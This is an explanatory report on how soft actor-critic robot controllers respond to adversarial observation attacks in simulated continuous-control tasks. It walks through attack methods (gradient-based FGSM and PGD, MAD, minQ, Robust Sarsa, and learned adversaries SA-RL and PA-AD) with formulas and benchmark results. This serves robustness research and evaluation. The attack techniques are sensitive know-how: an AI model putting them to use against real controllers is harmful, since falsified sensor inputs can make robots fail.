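# Robustness of soft actor-critic agents to adversarial observation attacks in continuous control

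## What is a soft actor-critic agent, and what is an observation attack?

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. It suits problems where the actions are continuous quantities, such as the torques on a walking robot's joints, rather than choices from a short list. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced the algorithm, and researchers now use it widely to train simulated robots and some real ones. An observation attack deliberately falsifies a trained agent's inputs by a small amount. The attacker alters only the numbers that reach the controller, not the robot or the ground under it, but this can be enough to make a robot that normally walks well fall over.

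Robustness to observation attacks matters even where nobody expects an attacker, because sensors make errors too. An accidental error can do no more damage than the most harmful error of the same size.

### A walking robot as a decision process

At any moment, a two-legged robot in a physics simulator has a state s, which consists of the height and tilt of its torso, the angles of its joints, and the speeds at which all of these are changing. The controller receives an observation of that state and returns an action a, which for this robot is six torques, one for each joint. The simulator then advances the simulation by a fraction of a second to a new state s′ and returns a reward r, which grows with forward speed. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, so a robot that walks steadily until the time limit gets a much higher return than one that falls early.

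Researchers formalise this loop as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition probability p(s′|s,a) and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. During training, algorithms usually weight a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the action-value Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

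In the standard simulated tasks, the observation is normally a faithful copy of the state, so much of the literature uses the two words interchangeably. On hardware, the observation and the state differ. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes how the inventors of SAC trained a small four-legged robot called Minitaur, whose controller received motor angles and the body's roll and pitch, with delays. The present reading alone did not determine what would happen next, so they fed the networks the current and the past five observations and actions. An observation attack deliberately makes the observation differ from the state.

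### How SAC learns

Most reinforcement learning algorithms look for the policy with the highest expected return. SAC adds a bonus for randomness:

J(π) = Σₜ E[ r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ]

H is the entropy of the action distribution, the expected value of −log π(a|s), which is large when the policy spreads its probability over many actions. The temperature α sets the weight of entropy relative to reward, and as α approaches zero the objective reduces to the ordinary one, which counts only reward. The entropy bonus mainly encourages exploration. Without it, a walking agent that settles on the first shuffling gait that earns any reward may never learn to stride. The bonus keeps the policy trying alternatives and spreads probability evenly over actions it estimates to be equally good.

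SAC trains two kinds of neural network. The actor maps an observation to a distribution over actions, and the critic estimates Q(s,a), which here includes future entropy bonuses. After every step in the simulator, SAC stores the tuple (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer, which holds up to a million records in Haarnoja and colleagues' published configuration. It then draws 256 records at random and uses them to update the networks.

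For the critic, the algorithm first computes a target value:

y = r + γ [ min(Q̄₁(s′,a′), Q̄₂(s′,a′)) − α log π(a′|s′) ]

Here a′ is sampled from the current actor in state s′. Each critic is then adjusted slightly to reduce the squared difference between Q(s,a) and y. The bars mark copies of the critics that move 0.5 percent of the way towards the originals at each update, which keeps the target more stable. Because a′ comes from the current actor, the stored record only has to supply how the body responded to a, which does not depend on the policy that chose a. The agent can therefore still learn from experience collected by earlier, clumsier policies, which is what "off-policy" means.

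SAC uses two critics because a learned critic makes mistakes, and an actor that maximises the critic's output drifts towards the actions it overrates. Taking the lower of two independently trained estimates counteracts this bias. A single critic was enough to learn to control even a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions, but Haarnoja and colleagues found that two sped up learning considerably on the harder tasks. Implementations differ. For example, the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a version with N critics in which the actor follows their average. An attacker who wants to exploit a SAC agent's critic therefore has to choose one of the critics or a combination of them.

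The actor outputs a mean μ(s) and a spread σ(s) for each action dimension. SAC draws standard normal noise ξ, forms u = μ(s) + σ(s)ξ, and squashes the result with the hyperbolic tangent, a = tanh(u), so that every action lies between −1 and 1, as motors with limited torque require. The squashing changes the probability density, and the algorithm corrects for it by subtracting Σᵢ log(1 − tanh²(uᵢ)) from the log-density of the Gaussian. It also flattens the response near the limits: if a joint is already close to full torque, a further shift in u barely alters the action. To improve the actor, SAC minimises

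α log π(a|s) − min(Q₁(s,a), Q₂(s,a))

averaged over states from the buffer. Since a is a differentiable function of the actor's outputs, the gradient runs from the critic back through the action into the actor's weights. Run one stage further, to the observation itself, the same chain of derivatives tells an attacker which way to push the input.

In the first version of SAC, the designer had to tune the temperature α by hand, through the scale of the rewards. The later paper automated this. The designer sets a target entropy, and the algorithm raises α when the policy's entropy is below the target and lowers it when the entropy is above. The default target is minus the number of action dimensions, which is −6 for the two-legged walker. The target can be negative because the entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative.

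SAC agents usually act without randomness at test time. Haarnoja and colleagues evaluated their agents with the mean action, tanh(μ(s)), because it generally earned a higher return than sampling, as they showed on a four-legged task. An agent evaluated this way is a deterministic function from observation to action, so an attacker who knows that function can predict exactly how the agent will respond to any altered input. Any protection the entropy bonus gives must therefore come from its effect on the network during training.

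### Why most of the evidence concerns a different algorithm

Most research on observation attacks in continuous control used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO is on-policy, meaning it needs new samples from the current policy for nearly every update, so it takes more experience to train. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, trained SAC agents on four standard tasks in 0.5 to 3 million simulator steps. Most PPO-based methods needed at least 5 million steps on three of the tasks and 10 million on the fourth.

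SAC and PPO differ in two other ways that affect robustness. PPO learns the value V(s) of a state and has no network for Q(s,a), so an attack that follows the gradient of Q can be applied directly to SAC but not to PPO. Also, several of the best-known defences alternate between training the agent and training an adversary against a frozen copy of it. This works well with on-policy training but is poorly suited to SAC, which updates its policy after almost every step. Nakanishi and colleagues found no published application of the existing defences to SAC and built the SAC versions for their comparison themselves. Findings on PPO can suggest hypotheses about SAC, but each one needs to be tested on SAC.

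### The observation attack, formally

The usual definition of an observation attack uses the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020). An SA-MDP is an ordinary MDP with a set B(s) of permitted observations for each state s and an adversary ν that picks one of them, ν(s) ∈ B(s). The paper's experiments cover PPO and two other algorithms, but not SAC.

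1. The environment is in its true state s.
2. The adversary replaces the observation with ν(s).
3. The agent chooses its action from π(·|ν(s)).
4. The environment moves to s′ according to p(s′|s,a) and pays the reward for the true states s and s′ and the action a.

Suppose the walker's torso is tipping forward and the adversary reports a slightly smaller tilt. The controller then applies torques suited to a more upright body, so the real torso keeps tipping, and the reward depends on that real motion. The adversary can do harm only by changing the controller's actions. But the limit B(s) applies to each step separately, so an attack can accumulate many small errors in timing and balance over an episode of hundreds of steps.

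Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary ν depends only on the current state and does not change over time. Once ν is fixed, the agent and adversary together behave like a single, worse policy, so the standard equations for evaluating a policy still apply. The optimal adversary for a given agent is the ν that minimizes the agent's expected return. This differs from ordinary sensor noise, which is usually modeled with a partially observable MDP that assigns each observation a fixed probability, because the adversary picks whichever permitted observation hurts this particular policy most.

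In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one, but this can fail in an SA-MDP. Zhang and colleagues built a three-state example in which the policy that is best without an adversary gets zero return once the adversary disguises the states as one another, while a policy that acts at random is unaffected by the disguise and keeps a positive return. They also proved that an SA-MDP may have no policy that is best from every starting state, so there may be no single "most robust agent". The three-state example permits far larger disguises than the small shifts allowed in robot experiments, so it gives no reason to expect that a SAC walker would do better under attack by sampling its actions instead of using the mean.

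### What an observation attack is not

The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for an attacker: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. An attack on the environment changes the dynamics, such as the mass of a leg or the friction of the floor, but the agent still observes the true state. An attack on actions corrupts the torque commands between the controller and the motors. Poisoning attacks corrupt rewards or other training data while the agent is still learning. Changing the reward function after training would not affect the agent's behaviour, since the actor does not use rewards to choose actions. The observation attacks in this report target a trained agent with fixed weights.

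These distinctions matter for SAC in particular because its inventors, Haarnoja and colleagues, describe it as robust. Their Minitaur robot learned to walk on flat ground in about two hours, then managed a slope, a barrier of wooden blocks and a set of steps without further training. The inventors attribute this to entropy maximisation. These tests changed the terrain but left the sensor readings accurate, so they do not show that the robot would cope with a falsified tilt reading. The two kinds of robustness may still be related. Nakanishi and colleagues point out that an agent with false observations experiences something like altered dynamics, since it cannot tell a disguised state from a real one.

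### How large a perturbation, and in what units

Nearly all experiments define B(s) by a norm and a perturbation budget ε. Write δ for the difference between the altered and the true observation. Under the L∞ norm the attacker may change every coordinate, each by at most ε:

maxᵢ |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Under the L2 norm, the limit applies to the overall length of the change, √(Σᵢ δᵢ²) ≤ ε, so a large change in one coordinate leaves less room for changes in the others. The same ε can allow a much larger overall change under the L∞ norm. In d dimensions, an attacker who changes every coordinate by the full ε that L∞ allows produces a change of L2 length ε√d, which is more than ten times ε when there are 111 coordinates.

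The effect of a given ε also depends on units. A shift of 0.15 in a joint angle measured in radians is nearly 9 degrees, a serious error for a balancing machine, while the same shift in the angular velocity of a swinging leg, in radians per second, may be negligible. Experimenters avoid this mismatch by normalising each coordinate, typically by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues measure ε on normalised observations in their robot tasks, so a budget of 0.15 lets the attacker move each coordinate by up to 0.15 of its standard deviation. But if the means and deviations come from the states each agent visited in training, two agents attacked at the same ε can face physically different perturbations, with larger ones for the agent whose gait varied more.

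Four tasks recur in the literature, all from the OpenAI Gym benchmark collection and run in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The budgets below are those that Nakanishi and colleagues used and describe as common in earlier work. The last column is calculated as ε√d.

| Task | Body | Observation size | Action size | L∞ budget ε | Largest L2 change within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | two-legged runner, moving in a plane | 17 | 6 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
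| Hopper | one-legged jumper, moving in a plane | 11 | 3 | 0.075 | 0.25 |
| Walker2d | two-legged walker, moving in a plane | 17 | 6 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Ant | four-legged walker in three dimensions | 111 | 8 | 0.15 | 1.58 |

These values are conventions. HalfCheetah and Walker2d have observations and actions of the same size, but the HalfCheetah attacker gets three times the budget, so a larger drop in return on HalfCheetah would not show that its agents are more fragile. The conventions also vary, and Zhang and colleagues allowed 0.2 on Ant when they attacked DDPG, an older off-policy algorithm. The attacker on Ant can perturb 111 numbers to influence 8 torques, which gives it far more room than the 11 numbers and 3 torques on Hopper.

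### What the attacker knows

Attackers with the same budget for changing the observation can differ in what they know about the agent. A white-box attacker has the agent's networks and can compute gradients through them. Without that access, a black-box attacker must work from the agent's visible behaviour or build a perturbation against a substitute network, which may or may not transfer to the agent. Both kinds of attacker can compute a perturbation directly or train another network to produce it.

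A white-box attack on SAC may assume access to the actor alone or to the critics as well. A trained walking robot needs only its actor, and a manufacturer need not ship the critics, which are used only in training. An attacker who copies the controller from the robot would obtain only the actor, while one who breaks into the training servers might also obtain the critics. Zhang and colleagues object to attacks that rely on the agent's own critic for a related reason. The critic belongs to the training process, and if it is inaccurate, the attack is weak even when the agent is not robust. In the SA-MDP, both kinds of attacker also see the true state at every step before they alter the agent's observation of it, which on a physical robot would mean reading and rewriting the sensor stream in real time.

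## How do gradient-based attacks choose a perturbation?

At every time step, a gradient-based attack searches the permitted set B(s) for the false observation ŝ that maximises a loss L, which the attacker chooses as a proxy for harm to the agent. Attacks differ in their loss and in how thoroughly they search.

### Random noise and the fast gradient method

The usual baseline is uniform noise, which adds an independent random number between −ε and ε to each coordinate of the observation. Suppose one joint's torque responds almost linearly to small changes in the observation, with gradient g. Uniform noise then shifts the torque by ε‖g‖₂/√3 in root mean square. An attacker who knows g can shift it by ε‖g‖₁ by changing every coordinate by the full ε, with signs chosen so that the effects on the torque add up. If the torque is equally sensitive to all d coordinates, the attacker's shift is √(3d)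 times the shift from noise, or about 7 times on HalfCheetah (17 coordinates) and 18 times on Ant (111). The errors from uniform noise also change sign from step to step, so they partly cancel over an episode.

In tests by Nakanishi and colleagues, however, noise alone removed most of an undefended SAC agent's return on Ant. Noise is also a useful check on other attacks. If a gradient attack does no more damage than noise at the same budget, it has probably failed to find a good direction.

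The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which comes from research on image classifiers, takes a single step:

ŝ = s + ε · sign(∇ₛL)

This is the best possible perturbation under an L∞ budget if L is linear near s. Under an L2 budget, the attacker instead scales the gradient itself to length ε, giving ŝ = s + ε ∇ₛL / ‖∇ₛL‖₂, and the word "sign" is usually dropped from the method's name. Either version requires one gradient computation per time step. Their weakness is that they assume L is linear. Nakanishi and colleagues' SAC networks have two hidden layers of 256 rectified linear units, so they are only piecewise linear. A full-length step can cross several linear regions, but the gradient at s gives the slope only in the first.

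### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

ŝᵏ⁺¹ = Proj[ ŝᵏ + η · sign(∇L(ŝᵏ)) ]

Here η is the step size, and Proj moves any point outside B(s) to the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ budget, this means clipping each coordinate to within ε of its true value. Attackers often start from a random point in B(s) instead of from s. Nakanishi and colleagues used ten steps from a random start in their SAC evaluations and report that this was sufficient.

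PGD is a search procedure that does not fix the loss, so results reported "under PGD" in two papers may come from different attacks. Nakanishi and colleagues use PGD on a SAC agent to lower the critic's estimate. In *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the name for an attack that increases the squared difference between an action sampled at the true observation and one sampled at the false observation. They tested it on agents trained with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an on-policy algorithm closely related to PPO.

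### Changing the action as much as possible

The maximal action difference (MAD) attack, which Zhang and colleagues introduced and tested on PPO and DDPG, needs only the actor. Its loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the action distributions at the true and the false observation. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues assume a Gaussian whose covariance Σ does not depend on the state, and the problem reduces to

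maximise (μ(s) − μ(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(ŝ)) over ŝ in B(s)

The attacker therefore moves the mean action as far as possible, giving more weight to shifts in dimensions where the policy is usually precise. This loss reaches its minimum of zero at ŝ = s. The gradient is also zero there, so plain gradient steps starting from the true observation would never change it. Zhang and colleagues avoid this with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each gradient step.

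A SAC actor differs from their PPO actor because its spread σ depends on the observation. With hats for values at the false observation, the divergence summed over action dimensions j is

KL = Σⱼ [ log(σ̂ⱼ/σⱼ) + (σⱼ² + (μⱼ − μ̂ⱼ)²) / (2σ̂ⱼ²) − ½ ]

An attacker can raise the divergence by changing the spread alone. In one dimension, a perturbation that halves σ and leaves the mean unchanged raises it as much as one that shifts the mean by 1.27 standard deviations at constant spread. If the agent acts with its mean, as SAC agents normally do at test time, the first perturbation has no effect on the robot. A MAD attack that uses the full divergence can therefore use its perturbation budget on a harmless change.

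### Lowering the critic's estimate

A large change in action need not be a damaging one. The minQ attack instead looks for the observation whose resulting action the critic rates lowest in the true state. Written with the deterministic action tanh(μ(ŝ)), the attacker solves

minimise Q(s, tanh(μ(ŝ))) over ŝ in B(s)

For observation coordinate i, the gradient that runs from the critic through the actor to the input is

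∂Q/∂ŝᵢ = Σⱼ (∂Q/∂aⱼ) · (1 − aⱼ²) · (∂μⱼ/∂ŝᵢ)

The first factor comes from the critic and measures how the expected return changes with torque j. The second is the slope of the hyperbolic tangent. The third comes from the actor and measures how much its output for that joint changes with coordinate i. The attacker multiplies the three factors, sums the products over the joints, and shifts coordinate i in the direction opposite to the sign of the sum.

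The attack evaluates Q(s, π(ŝ)), where the actor receives the perturbed observation ŝ and the critic receives the true state s. An earlier version used Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)), which adds a term ∂Q/∂s to the gradient. That term pushes the attack towards observations of states to which the critic assigns low values. If the attacker reports that an upright walker is toppling, the critic returns a low value for the reported state, but the torques the agent applies in response may do little harm to the walker. Zhang and colleagues corrected the formula and found that the corrected attack was more successful.

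Nakanishi and colleagues follow the gradient of the mean of SAC's two critics. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) uses a single-step version called FGM_QAC on a SAC agent for HalfCheetah. FGM_QAC applies the L2 form of the fast gradient method to the same path, from critic through actor to observation, and holds the critic's state input fixed at the true value.

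A single-step attack has particular difficulty with SAC because the actor has learned to choose actions that nearly maximize the critic's estimate, where ∂Q/∂a is close to zero. FGM_QAC divides the gradient by its length, so the perturbation always uses the full budget, but its direction may depend on small gradient values in which the critic's errors are relatively large. Taking several steps from a random start gives the attacker a chance to reach points where the gradient is larger.

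### A worked example

For example, an agent might observe two numbers, x and y, and output one action, tanh(2x − y). If the true observation is (0.5, −0.2), then 2x − y is 1.2 and the clean action is 0.834. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.1 can move 2x − y anywhere between 0.9 and 1.5.

| Observation the agent receives | Action | Change in action | Critic's estimate, −(a − 0.8)² |
|---|---|---|---|
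| (0.5, −0.2), the true one | 0.834 | 0 | −0.0011 |
| (0.4, −0.1) | 0.716 | 0.117 | −0.0070 |
| (0.6, −0.3) | 0.905 | 0.071 | −0.0111 |

The MAD attack maximises the distance from the clean action, so it moves the action down to 0.716. The minQ attack maximises the drop in value that the critic predicts, and it moves the action up to 0.905. The critic's value estimate is highest at 0.8, slightly below the clean action. The move down to 0.716 is larger, but it improves the action until it passes 0.8, whereas all of the move up to 0.905 makes the action worse.

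At the clean action, the critic's slope is −2(0.834 − 0.8) = −0.067 and the slope of tanh is 0.305. The actor's input to tanh changes by 2 per unit of x and by −1 per unit of y. Multiplying these slopes gives a gradient of (−0.041, 0.021). Stepping against its sign raises x and lowers y, which gives the second answer, (0.6, −0.3). Under an L2 budget of the same size, FGM_QAC would step in the direction (2, −1) and reach an action of only 0.890.

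The example also shows how gradient attacks can miss the worst action. Suppose the critic's estimate peaked at 0.82. The clean action would still be above the peak, so a single step would still lead to 0.905, where the estimate would be −0.0072. But 0.716 would now be worse, at −0.0108. PGD from the true observation would also end at 0.905. A random start would be on the other side of the peak about two times in five, and from there PGD would reach 0.716. Running PGD from several random starts and keeping the worst result would probably find it.

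The choice between the two actions is just as sensitive to errors in the critic. If the best action were 0.82 but the critic's estimate were 0.8, even a perfect search would select the less harmful perturbation.

When MAD attacks a SAC agent, the tanh squashing does not affect the KL divergence, which stays the same when both distributions pass through the same invertible function. In the example, both corners move the inner value by 0.3, so they give the same KL divergence if the spread is constant. The attack picks 0.716 only if the attacker measures the change after the squashing. Two implementations of MAD could therefore choose opposite perturbations for the same SAC agent.

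### What the critic adds, and what PPO lacks

A small error in torque usually has little effect on the immediate reward, but it can reduce later rewards if it makes the robot stumble. SAC's critic estimates how much a current error will reduce those later rewards. Nakanishi and colleagues found that SAC-based agents were more sensitive to the minQ attack than PPO-based agents were to its nearest equivalent, especially the SAC agents that had trained against an adversary.

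The equivalent attack on PPO is weaker because only V(s) is available. The attacker can look for the observation ŝ with the lowest V(ŝ), but V(ŝ) is the value of being in ŝ, and the robot is still in s. On a PPO agent for Walker2d, Zhang and colleagues found that this attack lowered the return only from 4,620 to 4,589, while a stronger attack on the same agent lowered it to 914. Testing only the V-based attack would have made the agent seem almost immune.

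On undefended SAC agents, neither objective has a clear advantage. In Nakanishi and colleagues' tests, MAD and minQ left similar returns on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, while minQ reduced returns more on Walker2d. The difference is much larger for agents whose training penalised changes in action. One such SAC agent on HalfCheetah had a return of 5,837 under MAD but only 2,601 under minQ. MAD alone is a poor test of this training because the training suppresses the change in action that MAD measures.

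### Robust Sarsa, a critic of the attacker's own

Zhang and colleagues' Robust Sarsa attack removes minQ's dependence on the agent's own critic. The attacker runs the fixed agent, records sequences of state, action, reward, next state and next action, and trains a new critic on them. Sarsa, an older method for estimating the value of a policy from its own experience, takes its name from those five items. The loss has two parts:

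L = Σᵢ [ rᵢ + γQ(sᵢ′,aᵢ′) − Q(sᵢ,aᵢ) ]² + λ Σᵢ max [ Q(sᵢ,â) − Q(sᵢ,aᵢ) ]²

The first sum makes the critic consistent with the recorded rewards. In the second, the maximum runs over actions â close to aᵢ, for instance within 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, a critic can have sharp local dips that do not correspond to anything in the simulator, and its gradient leads the attacker to one of them. After training the critic with the penalty, the attacker uses it in the minQ update. The attack does not need the agent's own critic, but it is still a white-box attack because it needs gradients through the actor.

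Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on PPO and DDPG agents. On a PPO Hopper agent, the attack reduced the return to 2,757 without the penalty and 779 with it, which supports their explanation. But on a PPO Humanoid agent, the attack did more damage without the penalty, reducing the return to 716, compared with 1,036 with the penalty.

An attacker may train a Sarsa critic instead of using SAC's own critics because it leaves out the entropy bonuses, which the attacker has no interest in reducing, and learns only from the final policy's experience. Whether this yields a stronger attack depends on the task. Against undefended SAC agents, Nakanishi and colleagues found Robust Sarsa more damaging than minQ on Walker2d and less damaging on HalfCheetah. They trained the Robust Sarsa critic several times with different settings and kept the worst result for the agent, so Robust Sarsa had more attempts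 than minQ.

### Saturated actions can hide a weakness

SAC squashes actions, which also shrinks the minQ gradient through the factor 1 − a². This factor is 0.305 in the worked example, but about 0.01 when the inner value is 3 and about 0.0002 when it is 5. A joint near its torque limit therefore contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

A small gradient sometimes accurately reflects how little the attacker can change the action. If the inner value is 3 and the attacker can move it by only 0.3, the action stays between 0.991 and 0.997, and the agent is safe at that step. The small gradient is misleading when the actor is so sensitive that the same budget could move the inner value from 3 to −1, reversing the torque from nearly +1 to −0.76. The gradient at the starting point is equally small in both cases.

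When the tanh that squashes actions saturates, it shrinks the gradient, and how badly this misleads an attack depends on the update rule. A step proportional to the raw gradient hardly moves the observation. Taking the gradient's sign or normalising its length corrects shrinkage that affects all joints equally, but not the imbalance between joints. The gradient still favours unsaturated joints, even if reversing a saturated one would do more harm. If MAD measures the change in the squashed action, its added noise can outweigh the remaining gradient and turn the search into a random walk. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh rounds to exactly 1 once its input passes about 9. Its computed slope is then zero, so even a sign step has no direction.

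Zhang and colleagues list "obfuscated gradients" in the critic among the reasons a critic-based attack can fail, and a saturated actor has the same effect. An evaluator can check for this problem by repeating the attack on the actor's output before squashing and by using several random starts. If either change makes the attack much stronger, the first result reflected a weak attack rather than a robust agent.

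### Attacking the whole action distribution

When the policy is stochastic, the attacker must also decide which quantity to shift, because the agent's action is a random draw. In the PGD variant that Duan and colleagues criticise, the gradient depends on single sampled actions. If the policy in the worked example had a standard deviation of 0.5 before squashing, the difference between two draws would have a standard deviation of 0.71. That is more than twice the largest shift in the mean that the attacker can cause, so an attack direction based on single samples would often be wrong.

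Duan and colleagues' distribution-aware PGD uses the distributions themselves. It maximises the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap:

D = −log ∫ √( π(a|ŝ) π(a|s) ) da

The search starts from a slightly randomised observation and takes 50 or 100 sign steps. On TRPO agents in three simulated car-navigation tasks, the drop in reward was on average 18.67 percent larger than under the best competing attack. Judging by the reported figures, most of this average comes from the button-pressing task, where the advantage was about 45 percent, compared with only 7 percent on reaching a goal and 5 percent on driving in a circle.

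The attack could be applied to SAC directly, since SAC also outputs a distribution, but it would probably help less for two reasons. First, a SAC agent that acts with its mean has no sampling noise, so an attacker can avoid the problem by differentiating the mean action. Second, for two Gaussians with the same spread, the Bhattacharyya distance is exactly a quarter of the KL divergence, so a sign-based search takes the same steps with either. The steps can differ only where the perturbation changes the spread, which doesn't affect the action of an agent that uses its mean. Duan and colleagues found the Bhattacharyya distance stronger than KL on TRPO, but a comparison on SAC would be needed to show whether the same is true there.

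| Attack | What the attacker optimises | What the attacker needs | Agents tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM and sampled-action PGD | difference between actions | actor | TRPO, by Duan and colleagues |
| MAD | KL divergence between action distributions | actor | PPO and DDPG, by Zhang and colleagues; SAC, by Nakanishi and colleagues |
| minQ with several steps | critic's estimate at the true state | actor and critic | DDPG, by Zhang and colleagues; SAC, by Nakanishi and colleagues |
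| FGM_QAC | the same estimate, in one L2 step | actor and critic | SAC, by Schott and colleagues |
| Robust Sarsa | estimate of a newly trained critic | actor and recorded episodes | PPO and DDPG, by Zhang and colleagues; SAC, by Nakanishi and colleagues |
| Distribution-aware PGD | Bhattacharyya distance | actor | TRPO, by Duan and colleagues |

### One step at a time

All of these attacks choose today's perturbation without planning tomorrow's. MAD ignores the future entirely. The minQ attack takes it into account through Q, but Q(s,a) is the return the agent would earn if it saw the truth from the next step onwards. The optimal adversary ν of the SA-MDP solves a harder problem, in which the value of the next state already assumes that the attack continues:

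V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of E[ r + γV(s′) ], with a drawn from π(·|ŝ)

The minQ attack can miss perturbations that do little harm unless others follow. For example, a perturbation that tilts a walker slightly may barely reduce its return if the controller receives correct observations afterwards, so minQ ranks it low. The same perturbation may be the best first step for an attacker who can also hide the tilt for the next twenty steps. Attackers trained with reinforcement learning can find such sequences.

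Within this limit, minQ has a theoretical advantage over MAD. If the critic were exact for the deployed policy and the search were perfect, the standard policy improvement theorem, applied to the adversary, would guarantee that attacking every step never raises the agent's expected discounted return. MAD has no such guarantee, since the perturbation that changes the policy's output most may improve the return. In practice, the conditions for minQ's guarantee do not hold exactly. Nakanishi and colleagues' undefended SAC agent on Hopper scored 3,199 without an attack and 3,281 under minQ. The slightly higher score under attack could come from an inaccurate critic, an incomplete search, or the difference between discounted and total return, so it is not evidence that no harmful perturbation exists.

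## How does an adversary learn to attack a fixed agent?

A learned adversary is a neural network that takes the true state of the environment as input and outputs a false observation. An attacker trains it by reinforcement learning against an agent with fixed weights. The network outputs varied perturbations over many episodes, and training gradually shifts it toward those that most reduce the agent's reward over the rest of the episode. Training can therefore find sequences of perturbations that a one-step gradient attack would miss.

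### The agent becomes part of the attacker's environment

In each step of the SA-MDP, the attacker sees the true state s, chooses a false observation ŝ, and then sees the new state s′. If the controller's weights are fixed, the process that leads from ŝ to s′ stays the same from one episode to the next. The attacker can therefore treat the controller and the simulator as a single environment, with these transition probabilities and this reward:

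p̂(s′|s,ŝ) = Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s,a)

r̂ = −r

For continuous actions, the sum becomes an integral. For a SAC agent that acts with its mean, no integral is needed, and p̂(s′|s,ŝ) is just p(s′|s, tanh(μ(ŝ))). The result is an ordinary MDP in which the attacker's "action" is the false observation. A large negative reward for any ŝ outside B(s) keeps the attacker within its budget. The 2020 paper that introduced the SA-MDP proved this equivalence. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used it to build a practical attack, now usually called SA-RL, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*.

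The equivalence requires a controller that responds only to the current observation. SAC's Minitaur controller also received the past five observations, so a false reading would stay in its input for several steps. Against such a controller, the attacker's state must include the recent false readings as well as the robot's true state.

An optimal adversary is an optimal policy for the attacker's MDP. Under mild conditions, standard theory guarantees that a single adversary is the worst for the agent from every starting state. The agent has no such guarantee in an SA-MDP. An adversary is optimal only for a particular agent, budget and reward function, so the same robot has a different optimal adversary after retraining.

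Zhang and colleagues computed an optimal adversary for a small grid world, where an agent earns 1 for reaching a target and loses 1 each time it hits a trap. The adversary could report any of the four cells next to the agent's true position. Without an attack, the agent walked straight to the target. Under attack, it hit a trap repeatedly, so its total reward fell without limit. The agent's policy was optimal for accurate observations and stored in an exact table, so neural networks did not cause the failure.

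### SA-RL learns the perturbation directly

A walking robot has too many states for an exact solution, so SA-RL trains a network as the adversary instead. The network takes the state s and outputs a perturbation Δ with one number per observation coordinate. The algorithm clips s + Δ to the budget, passes the result to the agent, and records s, Δ, the negative of the agent's reward, and the next state. After each batch, it updates the adversary with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO in these experiments.

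SA-RL is a black-box attack because it doesn't need the agent's weights or gradients. However, the attacker must know the reward and run the agent for many episodes. On a physical robot, that could mean many falls, so a realistic attacker would want a simulator and a copy of the controller, though it would not need to be able to read the copy's weights.

The SA-RL experiments used agents trained with PPO, not SAC. The table gives mean returns over 50 episodes for undefended agents at the L∞ budgets listed earlier for these tasks. It also includes PA-AD, a later learned attack described below.

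| Task | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

SA-RL beat both gradient attacks on every task. On Ant and HalfCheetah, Robust Sarsa made the robots stop moving, which left them with a small positive return, while SA-RL made them run backwards.

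Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when they describe the trained adversary, because a network with finite training only approximates the true optimum. Training may converge on the first attack that reliably makes the robot fall and miss attacks that would reduce the return further. The return under a learned adversary is therefore an upper bound on the agent's true worst-case return, up to sampling error. This bound can be loose. In the Ant row, PA-AD's attack lowered the return by 1,708 points more than the "optimal" adversary did.

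### PA-AD learns where to push the action

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, start from the fact that a false observation can harm an agent only by changing its action. Many different perturbations produce the same action. In the earlier example of an agent that outputs tanh(2x − y), raising x by 0.05 has the same effect as lowering y by 0.1. An attacker can therefore first choose the action it wants and then find a perturbation that produces it.

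Their attack, PA-AD, splits the work in this way. A network called the director learns by reinforcement learning which way to push the agent's policy. An optimisation routine then uses gradients to find a suitable false observation. Sun and colleagues call this routine the "actor", but it is not a trained network like SAC's actor. For a deterministic agent with continuous actions, the director outputs a target action â, and the routine solves

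minimise ‖π(ŝ) − â‖ over ŝ in B(s)

Sun and colleagues proved that, for agents with random policies in finite MDPs, at least one optimal adversary always pushes the action probabilities as far as the budget allows in some direction. The director therefore has to learn only the direction, and the routine can always push to the limit.

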